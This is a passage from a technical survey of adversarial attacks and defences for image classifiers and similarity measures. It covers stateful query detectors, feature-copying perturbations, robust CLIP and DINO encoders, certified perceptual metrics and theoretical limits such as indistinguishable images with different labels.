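Attackers, most of them adaptive, have evaded several detectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Ali and colleagues report rates of up to 99.80% against GWAD, 67.50% against QPA and 39.00% against AdvQDet. Lee and colleagues report no successful adaptive attack on their detector within 50,000 queries, but they tried only one adaptive strategy, on 20 images from each of two collections.

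Stateful detection also has a limit that a better similarity measure cannot remove. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, an attacker can do all the trial and error on a substitute model and send only the result to the real service. The service then receives one image with no near-duplicate in its history, which the detector cannot distinguish from a genuine user's new photograph. Chen and colleagues state that their approach cannot, by definition, detect such an attack, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for AdvQDet.

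How much this matters depends on how well the perturbation transfers. Li, Shan and colleagues consider attacks through a substitute less effective than attacks by repeated queries, particularly when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. But transfer can be very effective against an undefended network, as it was in Dubey and colleagues' black-box test.

Chen and colleagues therefore combine their detector with ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed on other networks. The training makes a perturbation prepared on another network less likely to work, and the detector makes it harder to refine one by querying the service. An attacker may still succeed before there is a sequence of queries to detect. When Ali and colleagues ran a standard attack against a classifier protected by AdvQDet, 4.5% of the ImageNet pictures received a wrong label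 on the attack's first query.

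## When the similarity measure is the target

Most of the defences so far measure similarity with a neural network, so an attacker can attack that network instead of the classifier. If a small perturbation can give an image almost any features, the attacker can choose which stored images or earlier queries it resembles. Researchers demonstrated such perturbations in 2015, before most of these defences existed.

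### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one image so that its features imitated those of an unrelated one. The attack starts from a source image, such as a car, and a guide image, such as a dog. It looks for

I* = the image I that minimises ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖², subject to ‖I − source‖∞ ≤ δ

where φ computes the features in a chosen layer and δ is usually 10/255. The attack uses no labels. To a person, the result still looks like the car, with no trace of the dog.

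In the 2016 version of the paper, Sabour and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures on CaffeNet, an early image network. None of the altered pictures kept its source's label, and 95% received the guide's label. In the last hidden layer, the distance to the guide typically fell to 12% of its original value.

In 71% of the pairs, the altered picture also had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, and in 95% they shared at least two. With GoogLeNet, these figures were 87% and 100%. A vote among the neighbours in that layer would therefore label the car "dog" about as confidently as it would a real photograph of a dog.

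Sabour and colleagues modelled the surface of natural images around the guide image in feature space and found that the altered pictures fitted it well. This weakens the argument that a perturbation pushes an image off the surface. The altered pictures were on it but in the wrong place, so projecting them back onto it would change little.

Ordinary adversarial examples, which aim only for a wrong label, had features much less typical of the images around them than examples made to copy features did. A defence that detects label attacks because their neighbours disagree may therefore miss attacks that copy features, and testing it only on label attacks would not reveal this.

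Early layers were harder to manipulate. In CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, the distance to the guide fell only to 66% of its original value. The attack often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, unless the perturbation was large enough for traces of the guide to show. Both limits may help explain why Papernot and McDaniel's attack on DkNN, which matched first-layer features, did so little damage on MNIST.

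The weakness does not come from training alone. In a network with random orthonormal weights, the attack brought the last-layer features as close to the guide image's as it did in the trained network. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure is partly responsible. If so, more training images may not remove the problem.

### Losing the original of a near-duplicate

An attacker who wants to hide a copy from a near-duplicate search only has to move the copy's features away from those of the original, without imitating any particular image. *ARIA* (Andriushchenko, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested this on image attribution, which matches a picture found online to a trusted original so that people can see where it came from and whether someone has edited it.

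The attack used 50 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 to increase the distance between the copy's features and the original's. The experimenters saved each perturbed copy as a JPEG before testing it, so the perturbation had to survive compression. The database held the originals and two million other images. The table shows how often the search returned the right original first. "Edited" queries have altered content, while "distorted" ones have changes such as added noise, rotation or resizing.

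| Matcher | Edited | Edited, attacked | Distorted | Distorted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 80.1% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| New training images, no defence | 88.6% | 0.4% | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| New training images, ARIA | 91.6% | 85.1% | 96.4% | 83.0% |

The earlier matcher found most originals when the queries were unperturbed, but none when they were attacked. Training on a million more varied pictures made it much better on unperturbed queries, but it still had almost no defence against attacks.

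ARIA trains the matcher much as AdvQDet later trained its encoder, with up to three rounds of PGD before each update. Training takes about twice as long as usual. The table shows a version trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, half the size used in the test.

Most of the improvement on unperturbed queries came from the new training images. ARIA scored three percentage points higher on edited queries and 1.4 points lower on distorted ones than an undefended matcher trained on the same images. It also protects only partly against attacks. In an easier test, with distorted queries and only 500 other images in the database, the same version found 98.4% of the originals without an attack, but 50.6% under an attack with a perturbation size of 16/255.

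ARIA reduced correct matches much more for OSCAR-Net, a matcher with a different aim. OSCAR-Net should match an unedited copy to its original but reject an edited one, so that a manipulated picture isn't given the original's credentials. The attacker tries to make it match an edited picture to the original. The attack reduced OSCAR-Net's score for rejecting edited pictures from 81.05% to 22.87%. With the strongest version of ARIA, the score under attack was 66.28%, but the share of unedited copies matched correctly fell from 66.35% to 38.11%. Training a network to ignore tiny perturbations but notice small edits is evidently harder than training it to ignore both.

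### Changes of neighbour without an attacker

Features can also be unstable without an attack. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut a 224-by-224-pixel crop from a slightly larger photograph, then moved the crop by one pixel. This removes a row or column of pixels at one edge and adds a new one at the opposite edge, as when a camera turns very slightly. For each crop, they found its nearest neighbour among about 1,300 pictures of the same class.

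The nearest neighbour stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for only 62.42% of the pictures with DINOv2 and 57.01% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. A single random shift changed the neighbour about 15% of the time with DINOv2 and 18% with OpenCLIP.

This test is stricter than a classifier needs. All the candidates belonged to one class, so a change of neighbour would not have changed the label, and many candidates were probably almost equally close. Labels were more stable than neighbours. With DINOv2, the label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 93.45% of the pictures. For OpenCLIP, whose accuracy Shifman and Weiss measured with a k-NN classifier, the figure was 85.37%, so a one-pixel shift can still change the label for roughly one picture in seven.

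They also describe a repair that needs no training. A fixed rule scores every smaller crop within the picture, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. A one-pixel shift usually leaves that crop inside the picture with the same pixels, so the features don't change. With DINOv2, this raised the share of pictures with a stable neighbour to about 95% and lowered accuracy from 84.11% to 82.66%. The method doesn't defend against adversarial perturbations, because they alter the pixels inside the crop.

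Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, compared ordinary changes with an attack on the smallest DINOv2 model. They used much the same attack and Oxford buildings test as Pulfer and colleagues, with 50 rounds of PGD at 3/255:

| Change to the photograph | Cosine similarity to the clean features | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 84.46 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 84.62 |
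| Conversion to greyscale | 0.96 | 83.84 |
| Blur | 0.88 | 84.91 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 28.55 |
| PGD | −0.62 | 0.46 |

Greyscale conversion and blur are easy to see but barely affect the search. The perturbation is practically invisible, but it moves the features further than any of the visible changes. A cosine of −0.62 means the two feature vectors point about 128 degrees apart. Tests with compressed or blurred copies therefore poorly predict how a similarity measure behaves under attack.

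Belousov and colleagues then tried cleaning the query before computing its features. They added random noise and used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove it. Heavy noise disrupted every attack they tried but lowered the retrieval score on clean photographs from 84.46 to 62.03. Light noise hardly changed clean performance but gave weak protection. In a labelling task, accuracy was 46.3% under PGD and 2.2% under SIA, which applies random transformations while computing the perturbation.

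### Testing a measure against human judgement

A similarity measure is useful for these defences if it matches human judgments of which images look alike. In the usual test, people see a reference image and two variants and choose the variant more similar to the reference. The measure's choice is the variant at the smaller distance from the reference, and its score is the share of cases in which that choice matches people's. Random guessing would score 50%. An attacker tries to reverse the measure's choice by perturbing the reference, which changes both distances.

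LPIPS, a measure from 2018, compares features from several layers of a network and weights them to fit human judgments of similarity. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed that an attacker can make LPIPS rate different pictures as similar or similar pictures as different. In one attack, they moved a picture towards a different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. The result was 16.2 times as far from the original in pixel distance as the noisy copy. In the opposite attack, they made small changes to a picture to increase its LPIPS distance from the original. That distance reached 3.12 times the average between two different photographs.

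Their remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and size reductions to both images, and averages the LPIPS distance over many transformations. It also compares more layers and randomly switches off a small part of the network. The figure for the first attack fell from 16.2 to 3.0, and for the second from 3.12 to 0.63. Agreement with people was 69.16%, close to the 68.65% for LPIPS on the same kind of network.

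Averaging over random transformations had already failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a similarity measure is harder to attack because the attacker must change features throughout the network, not just the final label. Their attack took the randomness into account, so weak testing alone does not explain the improvement. But if a near-duplicate is at 0.63 of the average distance between different photographs, an unrelated picture could still replace it as the nearest neighbour.

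### Training CLIP and DINO against perturbations

Croce and colleagues trained the encoder itself against perturbations, using two methods that each fine-tune an existing encoder on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255.

The first method, TeCoA, uses labels. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". In each round, TeCoA searches for the perturbation that most weakens the match with the correct caption, then adjusts the image encoder to restore that match.

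FARE needs neither labels nor captions. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training, it searches for the perturbation δ that maximises

‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

and adjusts φ to make this distance smaller. The new encoder learns to give a perturbed image the features that the original encoder gave the clean one. This also works for DINO, which has no text encoder.

The following results are for NIGHTS, a collection of human choices between high-resolution synthetic images. DreamSim, the leading measure on NIGHTS, combines three encoders tuned on the same data.

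| Measure | Agreement with people | Under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Under ℓ2 attack, size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| CLIP with FARE, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Even without an attack, the robust encoders matched people's judgments more often than the originals did. This is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did when Croce and colleagues used the same CLIP encoders to label ImageNet pictures. They suggest that the training suppresses details people ignore and favours features related to meaning and shape.

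Several checks support the robustness figures. More rounds of the attack made little difference, the Square attack did no better than the gradient-based one, and sufficiently large perturbations reduced the score to zero. The encoders also resisted ℓ2 perturbations, although they were trained only on ℓ∞ ones.

The protection was much weaker on BAPPS, a collection of small image patches with distortions. TeCoA raised CLIP's agreement with people from 68.2% to 74.1%, but an ℓ∞ attack reversed most of the correct choices, reducing agreement to 26.8%.

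An encoder that agrees better with people about similarity also doesn't necessarily give better labels from neighbours. In the pornography detector described earlier, CLIP with FARE recognised 92.2% of the unperturbed pornographic images, while CLIP with TeCoA, which had scored higher on NIGHTS, recognised 79.0%. Tuning the FARE encoder on NIGHTS made the detector slightly more robust but lowered the share of harmless pictures it classified correctly from 88.6% to 78.4%. Croce and colleagues think FARE does better here because it stays closer to the original features. They also think tuning on human choices can fit the encoder too closely to that one task.

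### Measures with a guarantee

All these robustness figures depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A proven limit on how far features can move would remove this dependence. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a similarity measure with such a limit. Its network, like one that Sitawarin and Wagner tested on MNIST, never increases the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained it to reproduce DreamSim's features and then tuned it on NIGHTS.

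LipSim scales its features f(x) to length 1 and defines the distance d as 1 minus the cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity is the dot product. A perturbation δ of the query x therefore changes its distance from a stored image z by

|⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(z)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1 can't change any distance by more than 0.1. Now suppose that the stored image a is closer to the query than b is. Their order cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

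(d(x, b) − d(x, a)) / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖

If the distances are 0.1 and 0.5, and the features of a and b are 1 apart, the guaranteed size is 0.4. In a 1-NN classifier, a would be the nearest image of the correct class. The smallest such value over all stored images b of other classes would give a guarantee for the label.

This guarantee considerably reduces accuracy. On NIGHTS, LipSim agreed with people in 82.89% of cases, compared with 96.16% for DreamSim. It was provably correct in 66.39% of cases for perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 0.14, 44.90% at 0.28 and 23.46% at 0.42. Even the largest of these sizes corresponds to changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by less than a third of a brightness step, while the usual ImageNet limit allows four steps.

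LipSim withstands larger perturbations in practice, but less well than the robust encoders. When Croce and colleagues tested it with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, its best version scored 32.8%, compared with 81.9% for CLIP with TeCoA. In their pornography detector, that version recognised 65.8% of the pornographic images without an attack and 26.2% with one. A better attack could lower any of these scores, but not the figures that LipSim guarantees.

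An existing encoder can also gain a guarantee without retraining if the system averages its features over many noisy copies of the query, as Wu and colleagues did in RetrievalGuard. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, use this average to guarantee a minimum cosine similarity between the clean features and those of any perturbed version. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, σ the standard deviation of the noise, ε the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With S = (1 + c)/2, the similarity is at least

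2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

For example, if c is 0.8 and σ is 0.5, S is 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(S) is about 1.28. A perturbation of size 0.25 lowers Φ⁻¹(S) to about 0.78, which gives a guaranteed similarity of about 0.57. An encoder whose features change less under random noise has a higher c and so gets a stronger guarantee.

CLIP's features change too much under noise for the guarantee to be much use by itself. With σ at 0.5, the similarity provably stayed at 0.5 or more for perturbations up to an average size of 0.101. Xia and colleagues raised this average to 0.455 by adding a small network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the features. Estimating c for these tests took 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

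A cosine similarity of 0.5 may also be too low to identify a near-duplicate. AdvQDet requires 0.90 or 0.95, though the scales of different encoders are not directly comparable. Under a strong attack, the improved CLIP encoder kept a similarity above 0.5 for 98.0% of images when the perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 2, 58.2% at size 4 and 5.4% at size 8. The usual ImageNet limit allows an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. Testing only with ordinary PGD would have made the encoder look much more robust, with 79.8% at size 8.

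A defense can also guarantee the decision that two images match without guaranteeing their features. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for perceptual hashes, short codes meant to be similar for similar images. Its system, DualShield, adds fresh random noise to both the reference and the query, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and returns the majority decision. If the probability of a match is at least p, no perturbation of the query with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can prevent a match. For example, this limit is about 0.31 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.89.

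DualShield also changes the reference image before publication, adding a faint perturbation that makes altered copies easier to match. An attacker who downloads the image therefore starts from a version that is harder to disguise. Across eight hashes, the two defenses together cut the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%. They guarantee robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to about 0.3, but not to crops or rotations.

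This preparation suits a platform that publishes a picture and later wants to recognise copies of it. It would not help with stateful detection, where the reference images are earlier queries that the attacker chose, or with databases of photographs that other people have already put on the web.

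## Near-duplicates that no comparison can separate

Even a similarity measure that agreed perfectly with people would not make comparison a complete defence, because the defence also assumes that images that look alike should get the same label. Two images can look identical to people and still belong to different classes. Conversely, a change that is small in pixel distance can alter what the image shows, and the classifier then keeps a label that no longer fits.

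### Images that nobody can tell apart

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, calls two different inputs Doppelgängers if a person cannot tell them apart. Whether two inputs qualify depends on the person and the moment, since someone who looks longer may notice a difference. Doppelgängers are adversarial if a classifier gives them different labels. In Kamberov's example, the network MobileNetV2 labels one cat picture a tabby and another a Persian, although most people cannot tell the two pictures apart.

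This condition is stricter than the usual one for adversarial examples. Kamberov also shows a photograph of a Labrador that MobileNetV2 labels a Weimaraner after an FGSM step. People can easily tell the altered photograph from the original, so the two are not Doppelgängers. Apart from these two pairs of pictures, the paper consists of definitions and proofs.

From these definitions, Kamberov builds a perceptual distance. Draw a point for every possible image, and connect two points if people cannot tell the images apart. If the shortest route between two images has n steps, their distance is

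n / (1 + n)

Doppelgängers are one step apart, so their distance is 1/2. Two steps give a distance of 2/3, three give 3/4, and images that no chain connects are at distance 1. An image's nearest neighbours under this measure are therefore exactly its Doppelgängers.

Pixel distance does not always match the difference people see. By Weber's law, the smallest change in brightness that people notice is proportional to the starting level. If they notice changes of 10% or more, they can tell 10 from 15 but not 100 from 105, although both pairs differ by 5. People may also overlook a large change in a part of the picture that they are not attending to. *Golyadkin's Torment* (Kamberov, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of infrared light just above 1,040 nanometres, which people see as a colour with about half that wavelength. Two wavelengths can therefore look alike even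 though visibly different ones lie between them.

A certificate of robustness in pixel distance may therefore cover only a small fraction of an image's Doppelgängers. Kamberov doesn't measure that fraction for photographs, which would require people to compare an enormous number of pairs.

### A chain from one class to another

A series of 101 pictures of a handwritten digit could run from a clear 1 to a clear 7, with the top stroke so slightly longer in each picture than in the one before that nobody can tell adjacent pictures apart. Training can move the point where a classifier's label changes, but any classifier that gets both ends right must give different labels to at least one pair of adjacent pictures.

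The argument is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Kamberov generalizes it by grouping all inputs that a chain connects. A classifier without adversarial Doppelgängers must give every input in a group the same label, so it can't use more labels than there are groups. If a problem requires more labels than that, it is not well defined and no robust classifier exists.

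Brightness under Weber's law forms a single group, because people can't tell 100 from 109, or 109 from 118, and so on up the scale. So no classifier can separate "dark" from "light" without adversarial Doppelgängers. Kamberov also constructs a scale with a break, where people can always tell values below it from values above it. The only robust classifier with two labels on that scale is the one that divides it at the break.

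All digital pictures may also belong to a single group, because a photograph of a panda can fade into one of a gibbon so slowly that successive frames differ by one brightness level in a few pixels. If they do, no classifier of arbitrary images can avoid all adversarial Doppelgängers. But the proof only shows that adversarial Doppelgängers exist somewhere along the fade, probably among the ambiguous frames in the middle. It doesn't show that a clear photograph of a panda has a Doppelgänger labelled "gibbon", so ambiguous classes can't explain why classifiers ordinarily fail on clear photographs.

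The share of inputs that have a differently labelled Doppelgänger limits how often an attack of this kind can succeed. Suppose brightness values are spread evenly from 100 to 200, the classifier divides them at 150, and people miss differences of less than 10%. Then only values between about 136 and 165, or 29% of the total, are vulnerable.

Even with a better similarity measure, the label would still switch somewhere in the chain of digits. Suppose a system stores picture 0 (the 1) and picture 100 (the 7) and compares queries with them by Kamberov's own perceptual distance. If the chain is the shortest route between the two, pictures 0 to 49 are closer to the 1, pictures 51 to 100 are closer to the 7, and picture 50 is equally far from both. Whichever label the system gives picture 50, one of its two neighbours gets the other label.

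### When robustness and accuracy are the same thing

For some classifiers, improving robustness and improving accuracy are the same task. Suppose a class contains 1,000 images in ten groups of 100, and people can't tell the images within a group apart. A classifier that mislabels one image in each group is 99% accurate. But every image has a Doppelgänger, an image that looks the same to people and gets a different label from the classifier, so an attacker who can swap any image for a Doppelgänger can always change the label. Correcting the ten mistakes would make the classifier perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

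Kamberov proves that this happens in any well-defined problem once the classifier is accurate enough. Let k be the largest ratio between the size of a class and the size of the set of images that people can't tell from one of its members. If the classifier correctly labels more than 1 − 1/k of every class, each of its mistakes has a differently labelled Doppelgänger. In the example k is 10, so the threshold is 90%. Above it, fewer than 100 images in the class are mislabelled, too few to fill a group, so each has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger. Kamberov calls such classifiers hypersensitive. There is no trade-off between their accuracy and robustness, because the only way to make them more robust is to correct their mistakes.

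Classifiers probably can't reach the threshold for photographs. If a photograph's Doppelgängers make up a millionth of its class, the classifier must label more than 99.9999% of the class correctly. At moderate accuracy, improving a classifier's accuracy can still make misclassified Doppelgängers more common. In one of Kamberov's examples, a classifier divides a line at the wrong point. Moving this point towards the correct one always raises accuracy, but if it starts far enough away, the number of misclassified Doppelgängers rises at first.

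### Small changes that alter the true label

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied perturbations that change an image's correct label but not the label the classifier gives it. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples. The same five researchers extended this work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained to ignore small changes still label it a 3.

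A simple defence for MNIST turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying a digit. This removes most small perturbations, so the classifier is very robust by the usual test. But if someone adds strokes of brightness 0.45 to a 1, a person may see a 4, while the system removes the strokes and classifies the original 1.

To produce such images automatically, the researchers took a test digit and searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes in size. They then altered the test digit to resemble it. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, on average 25.9 of the 784. The other blended the two digits, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

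Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An alteration succeeded if people agreed on a new label:

| Alteration | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

It is unclear how much agreement the 55% required. Tramèr and colleagues say that at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 digits, but they also count 34 digits with an unchanged label and 18 without agreement, which makes 107. The 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55 in its text, which brings the total to 100. The 55% may include digits for which the new label was the most common answer but fell short of 70%.

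The researchers next tested classifiers on the digits whose label had changed. The table compares an undefended network with one adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and with Binary-ABS, a defence that works on black-and-white versions of the digits. The first column of figures gives the usual robust accuracy, scored by the original labels. The others show how often each classifier gave the new label that people chose.

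| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | New label, few pixels | New label, ℓ∞ 0.3 | New label, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The defended classifiers resisted ordinary attacks much better but missed more of the real changes. But the size of this difference depends on the undefended network. The undefended network in the 2019 paper scored only 54% on the digits with few changed pixels and 0% at the 0.3 limit, about the same as the adversarially trained network. The samples were also small, with only about 21 digits for each figure at 0.3.

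A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues trained one network design against perturbations of limited size, and as they raised the limit, its agreement with people on the altered digits fell.

They also tested a classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. On all 100 digits altered automatically at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Both agreement rates match the shares of digits whose label had not changed, as expected from a classifier that nearly always keeps the original label. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a stable label even where the label should change.

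Such a classifier can still score well on ordinary test images. MNIST digits are centred, upright and high in contrast, so the test set contains few images like the altered ones. The test set also contains misleading clues that small perturbations can't remove. For example, having many bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, but other digits can have many bright pixels too.

### One distance limit cannot suit every image

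Suppose the smallest change that alters an image's true label has size 5, while another change of size 9 leaves the label the same. A classifier trained to ignore changes up to size 4 may still fail on the harmless change. If the limit rises to 10, the classifier labels the harmless change correctly but must also keep the old label after the change of size 5, when that label is wrong. No limit prevents both errors for this image, and a limit that works for one image may be wrong for another. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digit classes were easier to attack than others.

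In their photographic example, a picture of a tennis ball, noise with an ℓ2 size of 24.3 is nearly invisible, but a change of size 23.2 replaces the ball with a strawberry. Both are about four times the largest ℓ2 change that the usual ImageNet limit allows, so the example doesn't show that current tests on ImageNet are flawed. Larger limits are riskier. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and shower curtains are an ImageNet class. The main test of the Delft classifier used the same limit.

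On CIFAR-10, the problem already appears at the usual limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a study in which people viewed the images with which AutoAttack had fooled the paper's best network. It estimates that people would agree with the original labels for only about 90% of attacked test images, because the other 10% no longer fit those labels. The study was small, but it suggests that some of the network's errors under attack are correct responses to a changed picture. The paper's projections for larger networks and more training data also level off near 90%.

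A nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels makes the same mistake. If the database contains the original tennis-ball photograph, the version with the strawberry will probably be closer to the original than to any photograph of strawberries. In the MNIST experiment, changing about 25 pixels often changed the digit. Such a change has an ℓ2 size of at most 5, which is further evidence that the limit Hagai and Weiss used for MNIST was too large.

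When a defense compares features instead of pixels, its ability to separate near-duplicates depends on the encoder. An encoder that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore the digits on a speed-limit sign, as AdvQDet's false alarms suggest.

To avoid both errors, a distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With this distance, a 1-NN classifier needs only one stored image per class to label every query correctly. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

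That distance also conflicts with Kamberov's. Suppose the correct label in the chain of digits changes between pictures 49 and 50. A distance that matches the labels must place picture 49 closer to picture 0, which looks clearly different, than to picture 50, which looks the same. When a chain connects two classes, no distance can match both the labels and what people see.

### Declining to answer

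One option is to return no label for doubtful images. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Balcan, Blum and colleagues studied a 1-NN classifier on network features that abstains if the nearest stored image is further away than a threshold. It also deletes stored images that are too close to another class.

In their model, the attacker can move the query's features any distance, but only along a randomly chosen direction. They proved that a classifier that always answers has at least one class for which the attacker succeeds nearly half the time. If the classifier can decline to answer, the attacker is very unlikely to succeed when the classes are well separated and there are many features. The attacker has to bring the query within the threshold distance of a wrong-class image, and a random line in a high-dimensional space rarely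 passes that close. If the image is ten times as far away as the threshold, each additional dimension reduces the chance by roughly a factor of ten.

Real attackers choose the direction of their perturbations, as Sitawarin and Wagner did when they steered queries directly towards images of a wrong class. Balcan and colleagues also assume that the true label never changes, so their proof doesn't cover invariance-based examples. A digit changed from a 3 to a 5 may remain well within the threshold of the original 3, and the classifier would then confidently label it a 3.

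*Playing it Safe* (2019) describes another rule, which declines to classify images close to the border between two classes. The system attacks the query and gives no answer if a small perturbation changes the label. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, declining images in a narrow zone around the border reduced errors on adversarial examples more than it increased errors on clean images. The rule would decline ambiguous digits in the middle of a chain, but it would probably miss invariance-based examples, because an overly robust classifier keeps the same label under small changes.

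In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that, in two-class problems, a classifier that can decline inputs can become more robust only by performing worse on unperturbed inputs, no matter how it chooses which inputs to decline. Their experiments on MNIST showed the same trade-off with more than two classes.

Letting a system decline to answer doesn't remove adversarial Doppelgängers either, if "no answer" counts as a label. Suppose a system declines pictures 45 to 55 in the chain of digits. Pictures 44 and 45 look the same, but only 44 is classified as a digit. The same happens with pictures 55 and 56, where only 56 is. Kamberov warns of a similar effect when developers add a separate label for unfamiliar data. These mistakes are milder, though, because the system never calls one picture a 1 and an indistinguishable one a 7.

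### Limits and measures that adapt to the image

Another reply is to drop the fixed distance limit. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) proposes aiming for a classifier that gives the most accurate possible answer wherever data occur and, everywhere else, the same answer it gives at the nearest place where data occur. The safe region around an image is then wide if other classes are far away and narrow if one is close, so the classifier gains robustness only where this does not reduce accuracy.

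The k-NN classifier reaches this target as the training set grows, provided that k grows faster than log n, where n is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, log n is about 11, far below the corresponding quantity in the rule of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri. The two rules are not directly comparable, because their targets differ and neither result gives the number of images needed in practice. The distance used to define "nearest" also still matters, because in pixel distance the region around the tennis-ball photograph could include the strawberry.

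A measure can instead consider the direction of a change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes Projected Displacement, which uses the surrounding data to identify unsafe directions for each image. It scores a perturbation by how far it moves the image along the unsafe direction it most closely matches. If the only unsafe direction is (1, 0), a change of (0.3, 0) scores 0.3 and an equally long change of (0, 0.3) scores 0. The measure can therefore treat noise, blur and a change of colour saturation differently even when their ℓ∞ sizes are equal. In the experiments, it separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues implies that it could be right for every image only if it already solved the classification task.

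Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest how far present networks are from seeing as people do. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat. They did this many times for each class and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, the count is

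(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Dividing the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares gives an effective count of the directions in which a set of images varies. For variances of 4, 4 and 0, the count is 64/32 = 2. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a count of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class had about 10. Images that CLIP matched to a caption varied just as widely whether the caption was meaningful or a string of random letters. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost any image, which may be why a small perturbation can reach a wrong class.

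Across 18 networks, those with lower counts tended to have higher robust accuracy. Even the most robust networks had far higher counts than real photographs, and only their few classes with the lowest counts began to match human perception. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. People would also recognise cats in drawings, distorted pictures and noisy photographs, so the images they would call cats vary more than natural photographs of cats do.
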